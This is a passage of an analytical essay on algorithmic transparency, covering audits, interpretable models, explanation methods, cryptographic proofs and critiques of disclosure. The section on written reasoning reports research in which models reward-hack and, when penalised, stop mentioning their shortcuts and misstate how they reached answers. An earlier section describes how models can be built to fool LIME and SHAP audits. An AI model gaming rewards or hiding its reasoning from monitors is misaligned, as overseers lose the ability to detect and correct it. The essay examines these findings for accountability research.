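The outbreak is the more convincing explanation. That explanation also affects the argument of *Full Disclosure*, because the book's other study of the health effect has the same problem. But Ho and colleagues offer no evidence against the findings on inspection scores and customers, which they did not re-examine. By the book's own standard, there is evidence that the Los Angeles grades had effects, but nobody has shown that they achieved their purpose of reducing illness.

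*Digitizing Disclosure* found that people in San Francisco also responded to hygiene scores. After the review site Yelp began showing the city's scores, purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to the others. A prominent alert on the worst restaurants reduced purchase intentions by another 9%, and restaurants with an alert were less likely to receive a second one.

Leslie warned in an article from Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005) that the lessons of restaurant hygiene grades would not apply everywhere. Nearly all diners want a clean kitchen, but people choosing a health insurer want different things, so one grade cannot serve them all. Insurers might also try to improve their grade instead of their care. Both problems are likely with general-purpose AI models, because people use them for very different tasks and developers can tune them to do well on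 a published test.

### Gender Shades

The best-known AI example began as Joy Buolamwini's master's thesis at MIT in 2016. Her own struggles with face detection software inspired it, according to the Algorithmic Justice League's *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*. In the study that followed, *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru audited products that classify people in photographs as male or female. The products came from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, maker of Face++.

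Buolamwini and Gebru assembled photographs of members of parliament, with similar numbers of men and women and of people with lighter and darker skin. They then counted the errors that products from Microsoft, Face++ and IBM made on each combination of gender and skin tone. All three products did worst on darker-skinned women. In May 2017 the gap between the highest and lowest error rates was 20.8 percentage points for Microsoft, 33.7 for Face++ and 34.4 for IBM.

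They sent the companies their paper in December 2017 and named them publicly in February 2018. That August, Buolamwini and Raji (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test and added two companies that the first audit had not covered, Amazon and Kairos:

| Company | Named in the first audit | Overall error, May 2017 | Overall error, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% |
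| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% |

These rates leave out photographs in which the software failed to find a face. For darker-skinned women, the error rates of the three named companies fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. The gap between the best and worst groups shrank to 1.5 points for Microsoft and 3.6 for Face++, but IBM's was still 16.7. Amazon misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women and Kairos 22.5%.

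There are good reasons to think that the audit contributed to the improvement. IBM released a new version 66 days after the researchers sent out their paper, and the other two companies released theirs after about six months. The companies improved most on the group for which the audit had found the most errors. They could not have trained their software on the test photographs, because the researchers had not shared them. Microsoft described how it had changed its training data and its own testing. The audit also named three rivals at once, which gave each a reason to worry that the others would improve first.

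The follow-up cannot show how much of the change, if any, was caused by naming the companies. It covers only five companies, and they were not randomly assigned to be named or left out. Amazon and Kairos have no results from 2017, so they might have been improving just as quickly as the named companies from a worse starting point. The researchers added Amazon because police were using its face recognition software, and Kairos because it had publicly discussed the first audit. Kairos therefore knew about the problem and still had a high error rate. This may mean companies react more strongly to their own results than to a rival's, but one company is weak evidence.

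Outsiders, not the five companies, chose the groups, took the measurements and published the results, much as county inspectors decide the grade in a restaurant's window. Both cases are therefore better evidence for publishing independent measurements than for relying on self-reporting. Buolamwini and her colleagues could take their measurements because the companies sold access to any software developer, but nobody outside DUO could test its risk profile in this way.

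## The case for building transparency into the system

No disclosure law could have made DUO publish the reasons for its scoring weights, because nobody seems to have written them down. Advocates of transparent design argue from cases like this that developers need to plan for scrutiny before they build, because decisions made before an organisation describes its system to outsiders determine how much anyone can find out.

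A program records its decisions only if a programmer has written it to do so. Kroll, Huey and colleagues argue in *Accountable Algorithms* (2016) that developers have far more powerful tools while building a system than any they can add once it is finished. They also doubt that publishing source code achieves much, because even experts struggle to predict from code what a program will do. Testers can learn more by running the program, but they can try only a small fraction of the possible inputs.

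### Nine principles

*Towards Transparency by Design for Artificial Intelligence* (Felzmann, Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues, 2020) sets out nine principles, written mainly for engineers and modelled on privacy by design, a 1990s approach in which engineers protect personal data from the start. Privacy by design began as a set of broad principles and later became a legal duty under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. Felzmann and colleagues hope their principles might develop in the same way.

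| Stage | Principle | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Proactivity | Plan from the outset how outsiders will learn the standards behind decisions |
| Design | Integration | Document the data, its labels and the algorithms, so that people can trace errors |
| Design | Audience focus | Give regulators, affected people and the public the information each needs |
| Use | Data processing | Explain what data the system uses and where people step in |
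| Use | Decision-making standards | Justify the criteria as well as listing them |
| Use | Risk disclosure | State the risks, including bias, and what the organisation does about them |
| Management | Inspectability | Let auditors test the system on typical and unusual cases |
| Management | Responsiveness | Answer questions individually and in good time |
| Management | Reporting | Regularly publish how much the system is used, how accurate it is and what results from it |

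Justification is the most ambitious demand. A police force that sends more patrols to areas with more drug arrests, for example, would have to explain why past arrests are a sound basis for doing so. DUO would have had to defend its weights for vocational students before scoring anyone.

But Felzmann and colleagues concede that their framework contains no technical tools. An organisation could claim to follow most of the principles by producing the kind of text Amsterdam published about its holiday-let algorithm. To offer more than better paperwork, the design approach needs techniques that make a system itself easier to check.

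### Models simple enough to read

The simplest technique is to use a model that people can understand. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, wants developers to do this for decisions that seriously affect people's lives. She objects to the common practice of building a model that people can't understand and then using a second method to produce a "post-hoc explanation" of it.

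Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant or prisoner will be arrested again. It takes in more than 130 factors. A program called CORELS produced a rival model with three rules, which predicts an arrest within two years for:

- men aged 18 to 20;
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences;
- anyone with more than three prior offences.

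It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On data from Broward County, Florida, the two models had similar rates of correct and incorrect predictions.

CORELS looks for the list of rules with the lowest value of

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

where λ is the price of an extra rule. If λ is 0.01, another rule is worth adding only if it reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. Checking every possible list would take an absurdly long time even for a small dataset, so CORELS uses mathematical results to discard most of them unseen. It solved the Florida problem in under a minute.

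A short model lets people notice what is missing. COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current charge. Judges are supposed to allow for that themselves, but Rudin suspects that many do not know this. A short model also makes clerical errors less likely. If typists get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake. If a model uses only age and number of prior offences, a defendant can check the entries without help.

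Defenders of black boxes usually reply that complex models are more accurate. Rudin calls this a myth, at least for data that fit in a table with meaningful columns, such as age or number of convictions. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained much more by understanding the results, which helped them find mistakes in the data and correct their assumptions. Felzmann and colleagues do accept a trade-off, because advanced systems that predict better tend to be harder to interpret.

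Both can be right about different tasks. Rudin acknowledges that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, although she thinks developers can make image models partly interpretable without losing accuracy. A list of rules also can't draft a letter or write software. Her argument is strongest for the scores that governments and lenders assign to people, which are usually calculated from a table with a few dozen facts about each person.

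She suggests two possible laws. One would forbid a black box for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker one would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate readable models are at the same task. Outsiders could then see how much accuracy each black box adds, rather than arguing about whether black boxes are more accurate in general.

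Commercial incentives work against transparency. Readable models take more expertise to build, and a company can hardly charge for a model that consists of three short rules. COMPAS is opaque for commercial reasons. According to Rudin, experts designed it without machine learning, and its documentation suggests that people could understand it if its owner published it.

A readable model is easier to argue about, but it can still be unfair, as both DUO's formula and Amsterdam's welfare model were.

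### Dividing a score among its factors

Developers who keep a black-box model often turn to feature attribution, which divides the credit or blame for one output among the inputs. The best-known method is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017. It uses a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s for dividing a payout among the players who contributed to it.

Suppose a lender calculates a score by taking an applicant's income in thousands of pounds and subtracting twice their debt in thousands. It lends to people who score 30 or more. An applicant with an income of £40,000 and a debt of £10,000 scores 40 − 20 = 20, and the lender refuses. (A real black box would be far too complicated to write down like this.)

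SHAP compares the applicant with an average one, who might have an income of £46,000, a debt of £6,000 and a score of 34. Swapping in the applicant's real income lowers the score to 28, and then swapping in the real debt lowers it to 20. So SHAP attributes −6 points to income and −8 to debt, which together account for the whole 14-point gap.

In this example the order of the swaps makes no difference. But if the lender took off extra points only from people with both a low income and a high debt, whichever factor was swapped second would account for the whole extra deduction. SHAP therefore averages over every possible order, which assigns each factor half of the extra deduction. Ten factors can be arranged in more than 3.6 million orders, so software often estimates the average.

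Other methods fit a simple model that imitates the black box. Rudin points out that a perfect imitation would make the original unnecessary, so any imitation must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the black box 90% of the time, it is wrong in a tenth of cases, and an applicant cannot tell whether theirs is one of them. Some explanations also give too little information to be useful. Rudin shows maps of the parts of a photograph that a model relied on to identify a Siberian husky, and the maps for "flute" look essentially the same.

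A model that imitates another system can reach the same answers in a different way. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of racial bias. Rudin objects that COMPAS might not use race at all, since age and criminal history are correlated with race. She is right that ProPublica's model cannot show how COMPAS works inside. But COMPAS could still treat groups unequally, because a system can do that without using race, as DUO's did.

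An explanation can also make an unfair model look fair, which suits an organisation with something to hide. Aïvodji and colleagues (2019) coined the term "fairwashing" for searching out an explanation that matches an unfair model closely but looks fair. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack and colleagues, 2020) showed how a model can be built to deceive two popular explanation methods. Both methods feed the model artificial records, many of which look unlike any real person. Slack and colleagues built a model that could recognise these records. It judged real people by race alone and artificial ones by harmless factors, so the explanations often ranked the harmless factors first. SHAP was harder to fool than LIME, but both could be fooled. An auditor who compared the model's decisions on real people of different races would have caught the bias.

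Bordt and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve Their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that different methods and settings give different explanations of the same decision, with no accepted way to tell which is correct. A lender that expects a complaint may therefore not even need to cheat, because it can choose the explanation that suits it best.

This problem is much smaller when developers look for their own mistakes, because they have no reason to fool themselves. Rudin describes a medical model that used the word "portable" on X-ray images, which identified the type of machine rather than anything about the patient. She accepts that even a post-hoc explanation would have revealed this. Feature attribution is therefore reasonable evidence when the people checking the system choose the method and run it themselves, but it is poor evidence when the organisation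 under suspicion supplies it.

### The nearest change that reverses a decision

A loan applicant may care less about how the lender weighs debt than about what would get the loan approved. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) propose telling people what would have changed the decision. In their example, a bank refuses someone who earns £30,000 and explains that it would have approved the loan if they had earned £45,000. They think these explanations can help people understand a decision, contest it or change their circumstances, and the bank does not have to reveal its model.

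To find a counterfactual, a computer keeps the model fixed and changes the applicant's record, looking for the altered record x′ with the lowest value of

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the real record, f(x′) is the score the model gives the altered record x′, y′ is the score the applicant needs, and d is the distance between the two records. The first term penalises missing y′ and the second penalises large changes. The computer raises λ step by step until the score is close enough to y′.

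The answer depends heavily on how one measures distance. Wachter and colleagues suggest starting with

d(x, x′) = the sum over all factors k of |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, is the typical distance between people's values for factor k and the median. A change of £5,000 then counts as small if the factor varies widely between people. This measure also tends to leave most factors alone, which keeps the explanation short.

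The applicant in the loan example needs 10 more points, and could get them by earning £10,000 more or owing £5,000 less. Suppose the MAD is £12,000 for income and £4,000 for debt:

| Measure of distance | Earn £10,000 more | Owe £5,000 less | Nearer option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pounds | 10,000 | 5,000 | Owe less |
| Pounds divided by MAD | 0.83 | 1.25 | Earn more |

A measure that squares each change would instead give a mixture of £2,000 more income and £4,000 less debt. All three answers are true of the same model, and the lender chooses which one to give the applicant.

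Wachter and colleagues ran into this when they trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam scores and race. The network predicted a grade well below average for one Black student. With a simple measure of distance, the student would have needed to be white, score slightly higher in the exam and raise a grade average of 3.3 to 5.3, on a scale that normally stops at about 4. The MAD measure left the grade average alone and raised the exam score from 28 to 33.5, but it still changed the student's race.

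That result supports using counterfactuals, because they revealed the network's use of race without anyone having to read its 941 weights. But Wachter and colleagues wanted to find the problem, and a lender may not. If a lender's model penalised both debt and certain postcodes, the lender could truthfully tell every applicant about the debt without mentioning the postcode.

Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several different counterfactuals, chosen partly according to what a person can change. This makes it harder to hide a factor, but the organisation still chooses which ones to give. Their method also treats the factors as independent, but someone might have to change jobs to earn £10,000 more, and the lender might distrust people who have just changed jobs. They reply that an accurate model of causes is very hard to build, and that people can use counterfactuals to spot errors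 in their data without one. Spotting errors is probably the best use of counterfactuals. Someone who has no debt, but is told they were refused a loan because of a £10,000 debt, knows exactly what to dispute.

### Proving that everyone got the same rule

None of these explanations shows that an organisation used the same model for everyone. Someone selected for a tax audit may wonder whether the published rule chose them or an official did. Loi and colleagues want organisations to prove that they are consistent, and Kroll and colleagues describe a way to do it. Kroll and colleagues' goal, which they call procedural regularity, is for an organisation to announce a set of rules in advance and apply them consistently. The organisation can keep the rules themselves secret.

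The method begins with a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. Before making any decisions, an agency combines its rule with some random text, runs the result through a mathematical function that turns it into a short code, and publishes the code. Nobody can work out the rule from the code, and the agency cannot later find a different rule that produces the same code.

For each decision, the agency then publishes a zero-knowledge proof, which is mathematical evidence that the outcome follows from applying the committed rule to this person's data. The proof reveals nothing else, so the person can check it without seeing the rule or anybody else's records. In a dispute, a court can order the agency to hand over the rule, recalculate the code and confirm that it matches. The Max Planck Institute for Informatics' *Accountability in the Governance of Machine Learning* describes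 the result as an audit log whose integrity the public can verify.

Kroll and colleagues apply this to the American diversity visa lottery, which hands out a limited number of visas at random. Lotteries are difficult to check because any result could have come up by chance. An official could rerun the draw until a friend won, and the final list would look normal. The draw therefore has to use a number that officials can neither predict nor control, such as one from dice thrown in public after entries close. Officials must also be bound by the first result.

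As Kroll and colleagues acknowledge, procedural regularity does not make a rule a good one. DUO's program gave every student with the same characteristics the same score, so it could have produced a valid proof for each of them. The technique can also prove some facts about a rule's content, such as that it ignores race, but DUO's rule would have passed that test too. A proof also covers only the computation, not what inspectors conclude from a house visit.

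Proofs also take a lot of computing power. A research summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes a way to prove facts about how a developer trained a model, but the method handled only logistic regression, a simple statistical technique, and the researchers still wanted to reduce the computation it needed. Proofs are much easier to produce for a short government scoring rule than for a large neural network.

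### Reasoning that the model writes down

The earlier techniques work poorly on large language models, which are much too big to read and take free text as input rather than a handful of factors. But many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives developers something new to inspect. Unlike a post-hoc explanation, this text is part of how the model reaches its answer, since each word affects the words that follow.

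In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues traced how one of Anthropic's Claude models added 36 and 59. One set of internal steps estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it had got the answer, the model instead described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

Reasoning written beforehand is better evidence than that, but it is incomplete. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues added hints about the answer to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%.

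Training can make a model's reasoning even less informative. Developers often train models by rewarding successful answers, and models sometimes find shortcuts that earn the reward without doing the task, such as writing a program that passes the tests but does not solve the problem. In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tried to prevent this by penalising a model for mentioning shortcuts in its reasoning, but the model learned to take shortcuts without mentioning them.

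Dragan and Popa (2026) report in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that Google later did much the same by accident. In a small training run that was not part of any released model, a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model went on mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so penalizing the reasoning is the likely cause.

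If shortcuts rose in line with the signs of them, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. The model would have mentioned about 89 of the first 100 and 80 of the later 126, so anyone who counted only the ones it mentioned would have concluded that the problem was shrinking.

Google cites this run as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning. For outsiders, it means the reasoning is hard to interpret without knowing how the developer trained the model. They would also want to know how easily the model can control what it writes in its reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, notes that an earlier Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, turned out to have more of this control than any current model, but that nobody knew this at its release because the test did not yet exist.

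## The case that transparency fails without scrutiny of power

Critics concerned with power start from the fact that a developer could publish every word of a model's reasoning and still not have to answer anyone who objected to it. Supporters of disclosure can point to the American banks that improved their lending after they had to report their loans. The community groups that read those reports could also threaten the banks' mergers, and the critics would give most of the credit to that threat. They worry that debating what to publish distracts people from asking who has that kind of leverage.

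### Ten limits of transparency

*Seeing without knowing* (2018), by Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, is an influential version of this argument. They describe the reasoning behind most calls for transparency as a chain in which observing a system gives people insight, and insight gives them the knowledge they need to govern it. They then list ten limits of transparency as an ideal.

Transparency can be disconnected from power, because exposure only shames those who are vulnerable to it. Ananny and Crawford give the example of data brokers, companies that trade in personal information, which had so far withstood calls for transparency. If a corrupt practice continues after everyone knows about it, the public may just become more cynical. Transparency also relies heavily on individuals to find the information, interpret it and decide what matters, like shoppers in an imaginary market where everyone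 knows everything. Nor does it necessarily build trust. Sometimes the people who hold information distrust those who would receive it. Leonardo da Vinci, for example, kept the details of his submarine designs secret because he expected people to use them for murder.

Other limits concern how people release and use information. An organisation can hide something by releasing too much, for instance by answering a records request with hundreds of reams of paper. Openness can do harm, such as by exposing vulnerable people to a hostile authority. People can overlook the options between full disclosure and secrecy. WikiLeaks released a whole database of Afghan war logs, whereas Edward Snowden gave his files on government surveillance to journalists and let them decide what the public needed to see. Professionals also guard their expertise, and may put on a show of openness to strengthen their authority.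 Tobacco companies used public information to keep inventing other explanations for the harm their products did.

The remaining limits are about knowledge. People can see a system without understanding it, and Ananny and Crawford point out that children learn how complicated things work by playing with the parts as well as looking at them. Even a system's makers may not understand it fully. When Google's photo app labelled Black people as gorillas, engineers with complete access could not say precisely where the problem arose. Systems also change, so if a company released its code, training data and test data today, outsiders would still not know how earlier versions worked or why the company had replaced them.

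The list describes problems and gives examples, but does not measure how often each occurs. Better transparency would also fix some of them. A good summary helps when there is too much paper to read, and a published history of changes helps when a disclosure covers only one moment. But improving a document does not give its readers the power to punish anyone, so the limit about power matters most for accountability.

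### Looking across the system

Ananny and Crawford think of an algorithmic system as an "assemblage" of people, code, data and institutional habits. They would look across the whole system rather than inside any one part, because what it does depends on how the parts connect. In DUO, for example, the three scoring criteria, the caseworkers' preferences and the lowered standard of proof did the most damage together.

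They support this with a theory of truth, taken partly from the American pragmatists, according to which people establish truths through their relations with things and each other instead of uncovering them. You can accept the advice without the theory, because an investigator who thinks of truth as correspondence with the facts would still want to know what the caseworkers did.

Their alternative turns each limit into something to investigate:

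| Limit | What to ask instead |
|---|---|
| Disconnection from power | Who can withstand exposure, and why? |
| Harm | Who is at risk of causing or suffering harm? |
| Hiding by excess | Where does the system direct people's attention? |
| Secrecy or openness | How much visibility would lead to the result we want? |
| Reliance on individuals | Do people have the motivation, skills and allies to oversee the system? |
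| Weak link to trust | Who trusts or suspects whom, and does that depend on openness? |
| Professional gatekeeping | Whose expertise counts? |
| Seeing without understanding | Who can experiment with the system as well as look at it? |
| Technical limits | Does anyone understand it well enough to use it, or should nobody build it? |
| Change over time | Who was responsible at each stage? |

Ordinary disclosure rules are most likely to miss the question of whether anyone should build a system at all, because they usually apply after an organisation has decided to use it. The Dutch state commission that looked into DUO's profiling did ask this question.

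A regulator with a budget and a deadline has to limit what it investigates, but almost everything connects to something else, so it is hard to know where to stop. A very wide investigation could also worsen Bovens's problem of many hands, since each participant can blame all the others. Ananny and Crawford offer questions for an investigation but no rule for deciding who should answer for the findings.

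### Hollanek's argument from design

Tomasz Hollanek made the more radical argument in 2020 that opacity is inherent in design, so more careful design alone cannot remove it.

He first claims that design works by concealing, an idea he takes from the philosopher Vilém Flusser, who traced words such as "machine" back to words for traps and tricks. A carpet weaver hides the warp threads behind a pattern, so anyone who steps on the carpet sees one smooth surface. Software designers likewise hide a program's workings so that people can use it without thinking about them. Designers also build on earlier solutions without re-examining them, so any assumptions about race or gender in the old design pass unnoticed into the new one.

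Critique does the opposite, looking for the labour, business interests and old assumptions that went into an AI product. Hollanek uses the word to mean the methods of Critical Theory, a tradition that examines how social and economic arrangements give some people power over others, and of related fields such as critical race theory. His model is the eighteenth-century encyclopaedia of Diderot and d'Alembert, whose illustrations of artificial flower-making start with a dozen workers in a workshop and show the finished flower only at the end.

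Hollanek argues that there can be "apparent transparency", in which people see everything and learn little. If you take a smartphone apart, for example, you find all the components but not how it works or whose interests it serves. He contrasts critique with the usual technical idea of transparency. His example of the technical idea is a neural network from MIT that answers questions about pictures and displays each step of its reasoning. He concludes that only transparency that comes from critique can help us make technology that is less deceptive and more just, so designers must make critique part of their work.

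The claim about concealment conflates hiding complexity from people using a product with hiding it from people who want to inspect it. A product can do the first without doing the second. DUO's formula was simple, but students couldn't understand it because DUO didn't give it to them.

His point about apparent transparency is more convincing. Amsterdam's documents could show how its welfare model spread needless investigations across groups, but they could not settle whether the city should be scoring welfare applicants at all. Still, "only" is too strong, because disclosure can change what people pay attention to without Critical Theory. Some American executives first paid attention to their companies' total pollution because a law made them sign a report about it.

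Hollanek's proposed remedy draws on the work of the designers Anthony Dunne and Fiona Raby, who make objects intended to get people to question everyday life, and on "critical making", in which people explore a social problem by building something together. He wants designers to become more aware of their own biases and habits. He gives no example of a company that has built an AI product this way and calls for more research into how it could be done.

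Hollanek also doubts whether companies can criticise themselves. By the time he wrote, Microsoft had a committee of senior advisers on AI ethics, DeepMind had an ethics team, and smaller firms could hire consultants to look for bias and train their staff. He asks whether such critique is bound to be a compromise, and whether critics have to stay outside companies to remain genuine. He thinks some companies had begun to absorb ideas about gender and race. A company that makes its money by collecting personal data would find it much harder to absorb a critique of that practice.

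The doubt is serious because an internal critic lacks the power to impose consequences, which Bovens requires of a forum. An internal ethics team might catch a biased dataset, which the company probably wants to know about anyway, but the company can listen to the team's objections and still do what it had already planned.

### What critics can find out for themselves

Hollanek's best examples of critique come from outside the companies. In one, Guillaume Chaslot, a former YouTube employee, studied the site's recommendations without access to its code. His project, AlgoTransparency, used a program that searched for a topic, followed the first recommendation six times in a row, and averaged the results of many such runs. Anyone could repeat a single run by hand, and the project published its own code.

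MIT Technology Review (2018) reported that when the software started from the question of whether the earth is flat or round on 1 April that year, the most common words in the results included "flat", "NASA", "proof" and "secret". Chaslot and his colleagues concluded that YouTube favoured sensational videos because, as AlgoTransparency puts it, the algorithm's real objective is to maximise watch time. Hollanek likes the project because it leads from how YouTube works to why it works that way and who benefits.

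But the clicks alone can't establish a motive. YouTube personalises some of its recommendations, and the program used an account with no viewing history. It also could not count how many real people followed the same path. Google told The Next Web (2019) that it could not reproduce the results. YouTube also denied that extreme videos attract more engagement and said that viewing time was not the only factor in its system. Outsiders could find good reasons to doubt these claims, but YouTube had the viewing records that would have helped to settle the argument.

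Later researchers simulated ordinary use more closely. In *Auditing YouTube's Recommendation Algorithm for Misinformation Filter Bubbles*, Srba and colleagues (2022) programmed fake users to watch videos that promoted misinformation and then videos that debunked it, to see how quickly the recommendations changed in each direction. They recorded 17,405 different videos. Unlike Chaslot's account, the fake users had a viewing history, but real people choose what to watch for their own reasons and sometimes ignore recommendations.

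It is also hard to say what the criticism achieved. AlgoTransparency's *Our impact* says that YouTube added Wikipedia extracts to disputed videos and then took more than 30 measures that reduced the spread of harmful disinformation by 70%. In February 2021, a YouTube spokesman told USA Today that American views of extremist content from recommendations had fallen by over 70%. The Mozilla Foundation's *Congratulations YouTube Now Show Your Work* lists this claim among the company's excuses. If both figures come from the same source, the critics' main evidence of success is YouTube's own calculation. EU DisinfoLab's *The many faces fighting disinformation* praises AlgoTransparency's influence on public debate but describes its impact on platforms as "more difficult to understand".

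Hollanek's other main example is *Anatomy of an AI System* (Crawford and Joler, 2018), a huge map of what it takes to make, run and throw away an Amazon Echo, a voice-controlled speaker. The map begins with mining and ends with electronic waste. It includes factory workers, people who label training data and the speaker's owner, whose reactions to its answers help Amazon improve them. Crawford and Joler calculate that a child earning a dollar a day in a Congolese cobalt mine would need more than 700,000 years to make what Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, made in an average day in early 2018.

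Neither an explanation of the Echo's answers nor a model card would have included any of this, so the map supports the view that people who ask only about the model can miss important facts. But Crawford and Joler needed facts gathered by others to draw it. The miners' pay came from an Amnesty International investigation and Bezos's income from a Bloomberg index. Crawford and Joler also admit that the system is too complex, and too obscured by intellectual property law, for anyone to grasp fully.

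Critics can therefore do a lot without a company's cooperation when its product is open to the public, as the audits of face analysis software also showed. They can do much less when an agency runs a private scoring system or when the harm happens deep in a supply chain. Critique may help people decide which facts to ask for, but they still need someone to supply those facts, and companies can obstruct them. An article republished by The Living Library accuses Facebook of tempting researchers with access to data and rarely providing it, and notes that Facebook threatened to sue New York University's Ad Observatory. In Tech Policy Press' *The Sunday Show*, Brandon Silverman, who co-founded a tool for tracking posts on social media, says that after ten years people still had to rely mostly on observations, anecdotes and some leaked documents.

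### An audience that wants to object

People may not use information that is already public. Kemper and Kolkman (2019) argue in *Transparent to whom?* that nobody can hold an algorithm accountable without a critical audience, meaning people with the knowledge and will to challenge it. They draw on two and a half years of research into eight models that governments and companies used.

The 2050 Calculator was a British government model of energy use and emissions. Its developers made it open source, so anyone could examine the details, but noticed that very few people read the documentation. They also felt that people had become less inclined to dispute the results. The label "open-source" seemed to make the model more credible without anyone having checked it.

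Expert reviewers have blind spots too. The United States Congressional Budget Office reviewed Pensim2, a model that the British government used to simulate pensions. The office ran the same kind of simulation, which made it well qualified but also unlikely to ask whether this kind of simulation was a good idea. Even the people who built Pensim2 did not fully understand it. One developer knew how the model applied its parameters but had no idea how they had been derived.

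Kemper and Kolkman think a published algorithm prompts criticism only if somebody finds it meaningful. They take this idea from glitch studies, a field that examines digital errors and the art people make from them. A frozen screen might make you think about how much you depend on a computer, but most people just restart it. Kemper and Kolkman add that reviewers are always short of time. Organisations use models because they are fast, so a thorough review cancels part of the benefit, and the developers may have released a new version by the time it is finished.

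Fung and colleagues, who support disclosure, would agree with much of this, since the most successful policies they studied had community groups, analysts or regulators to read the reports. The two sides differ over where such an audience comes from. Supporters of disclosure can hope that publishing will attract readers, as the Dutch student profile eventually attracted journalists. Kemper and Kolkman think the audience has to be recruited and kept going, though they don't say who should pay for this, and they call for more research on the conditions under which transparency works.

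The 2050 Calculator offers some evidence that an impression of openness reduces objections, but that evidence rests on its developers' impressions, and people may simply have had fewer objections to begin with. Publishing CNAF's source code in France did not calm the organisations that were already challenging its welfare scores. Apparent openness may mostly reassure people who were not already suspicious.

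### Transparency-washing

Some critics think the purpose of transparency is to reassure. In *"Transparency-Washing" in the Digital Age*, Zalnieriute (2021) uses the term for a focus on transparency that diverts attention from a company's power and from what it does. She traces the popularity of transparency in debates about regulation to the agenda of technology companies, and examines initiatives by IBM, Google and Facebook.

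The full argument depends on how people judge fairness. Zalnieriute's *Against Procedural Fetishism in the Automated State* cites psychological research finding that people care a great deal about the procedure behind a decision, not just the outcome. A company can take advantage of this by introducing a procedure that looks fair without changing the outcome. Facebook's Oversight Board, for example, reviews individual decisions but not the company's overarching policies. People can then argue about how well the board handled a case while Facebook's business continues as before.

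Zalnieriute thinks governments and courts do much the same. Under the traditional American approach to privacy, a company could avoid liability by posting a policy that described how it used people's data. Judges in surveillance cases have examined how strict the safeguards are without asking whether the surveillance achieves its aims. She also cites a review of 26 studies of European and American privacy laws, none of which found that the laws had meaningfully improved how well people's data was protected.

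One of her examples fits the wider argument about power better than it fits the charge that transparency is a distraction. Google set up an outside council on AI ethics and refused to reveal how it had chosen a controversial member. Protests by employees then forced it to abandon the council. The complaint was that Google had disclosed too little, and the protests worked because Google depends on its employees.

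It is also hard to prove that a company is being cynical, because an honest first step and a diversion can look identical when they are announced. Outsiders can at least check whether the disputed practice continues and whether the company cites its new openness to resist stricter rules.

Aula and Erkkilä explain how this can happen without bad faith. Some people want transparency to hold the users of AI to account, while others want it so that the public will trust and adopt AI. A government that wants both has a reason to prefer the kinds of openness that reassure people. Disclosure may also reveal practices that are objectionable but legal. Much of the trade in personal data falls into a legal grey area, so people can learn what a company does with their information and still have no claim against it.

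### Is transparency insufficient or counterproductive?

The weaker of these critics' two claims is that transparency does not produce accountability by itself. Ananny and Crawford say that looking inside a system is "sometimes unnecessary and always insufficient", although they accept that people may need access to the code. Bovens's definition of accountability already implies this claim, but the critics also explain why a forum so often fails to appear: readers lack time or expertise, the organisation can survive the embarrassment, or the law allows what it is doing.

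A stronger claim is that transparency can leave people worse off than secrecy would. *Dark Sides of Data Transparency* argues that the openness required by European data protection law risks making people more ignorant and easier to manipulate, though it grants that openness can also help them think for themselves. The Calculator and the research on fair procedures make the stronger claim plausible, but showing it would require comparing what happened with what would have happened without the disclosure. Zalnieriute, for example, provides no evidence that Facebook would have faced tougher rules if it had never created its board. The case that transparency is insufficient is therefore much stronger than the case that it is counterproductive.

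Zalnieriute's remedies vary in how practical they are. She wants a treaty that binds AI companies directly, along with higher taxes, the break-up of large companies, public ownership of some AI technologies and bans on certain uses, such as biometric identification. A treaty could take a very long time. When she wrote, governments had been arguing for more than four decades about binding international rules for multinational companies, and the United Nations was still revising a draft.

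Bans are more realistic because a single country can pass one. They also need less information to enforce than most other rules. A regulator enforcing a limit on a face recognition system's error rates needs reliable results for every group, while one enforcing a ban only needs to know whether somebody is using the system, although even that can be hard to discover.

Aula and Erkkilä make a more modest request. They ask for institutions through which affected people and campaign groups can control how organisations use AI. They do not design such an institution, but the French welfare case gives some idea of what one could look like. The organisations that took CNAF to court did not need its permission, although part of their case relies on CNAF's own study.

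## The case that transparency can do harm

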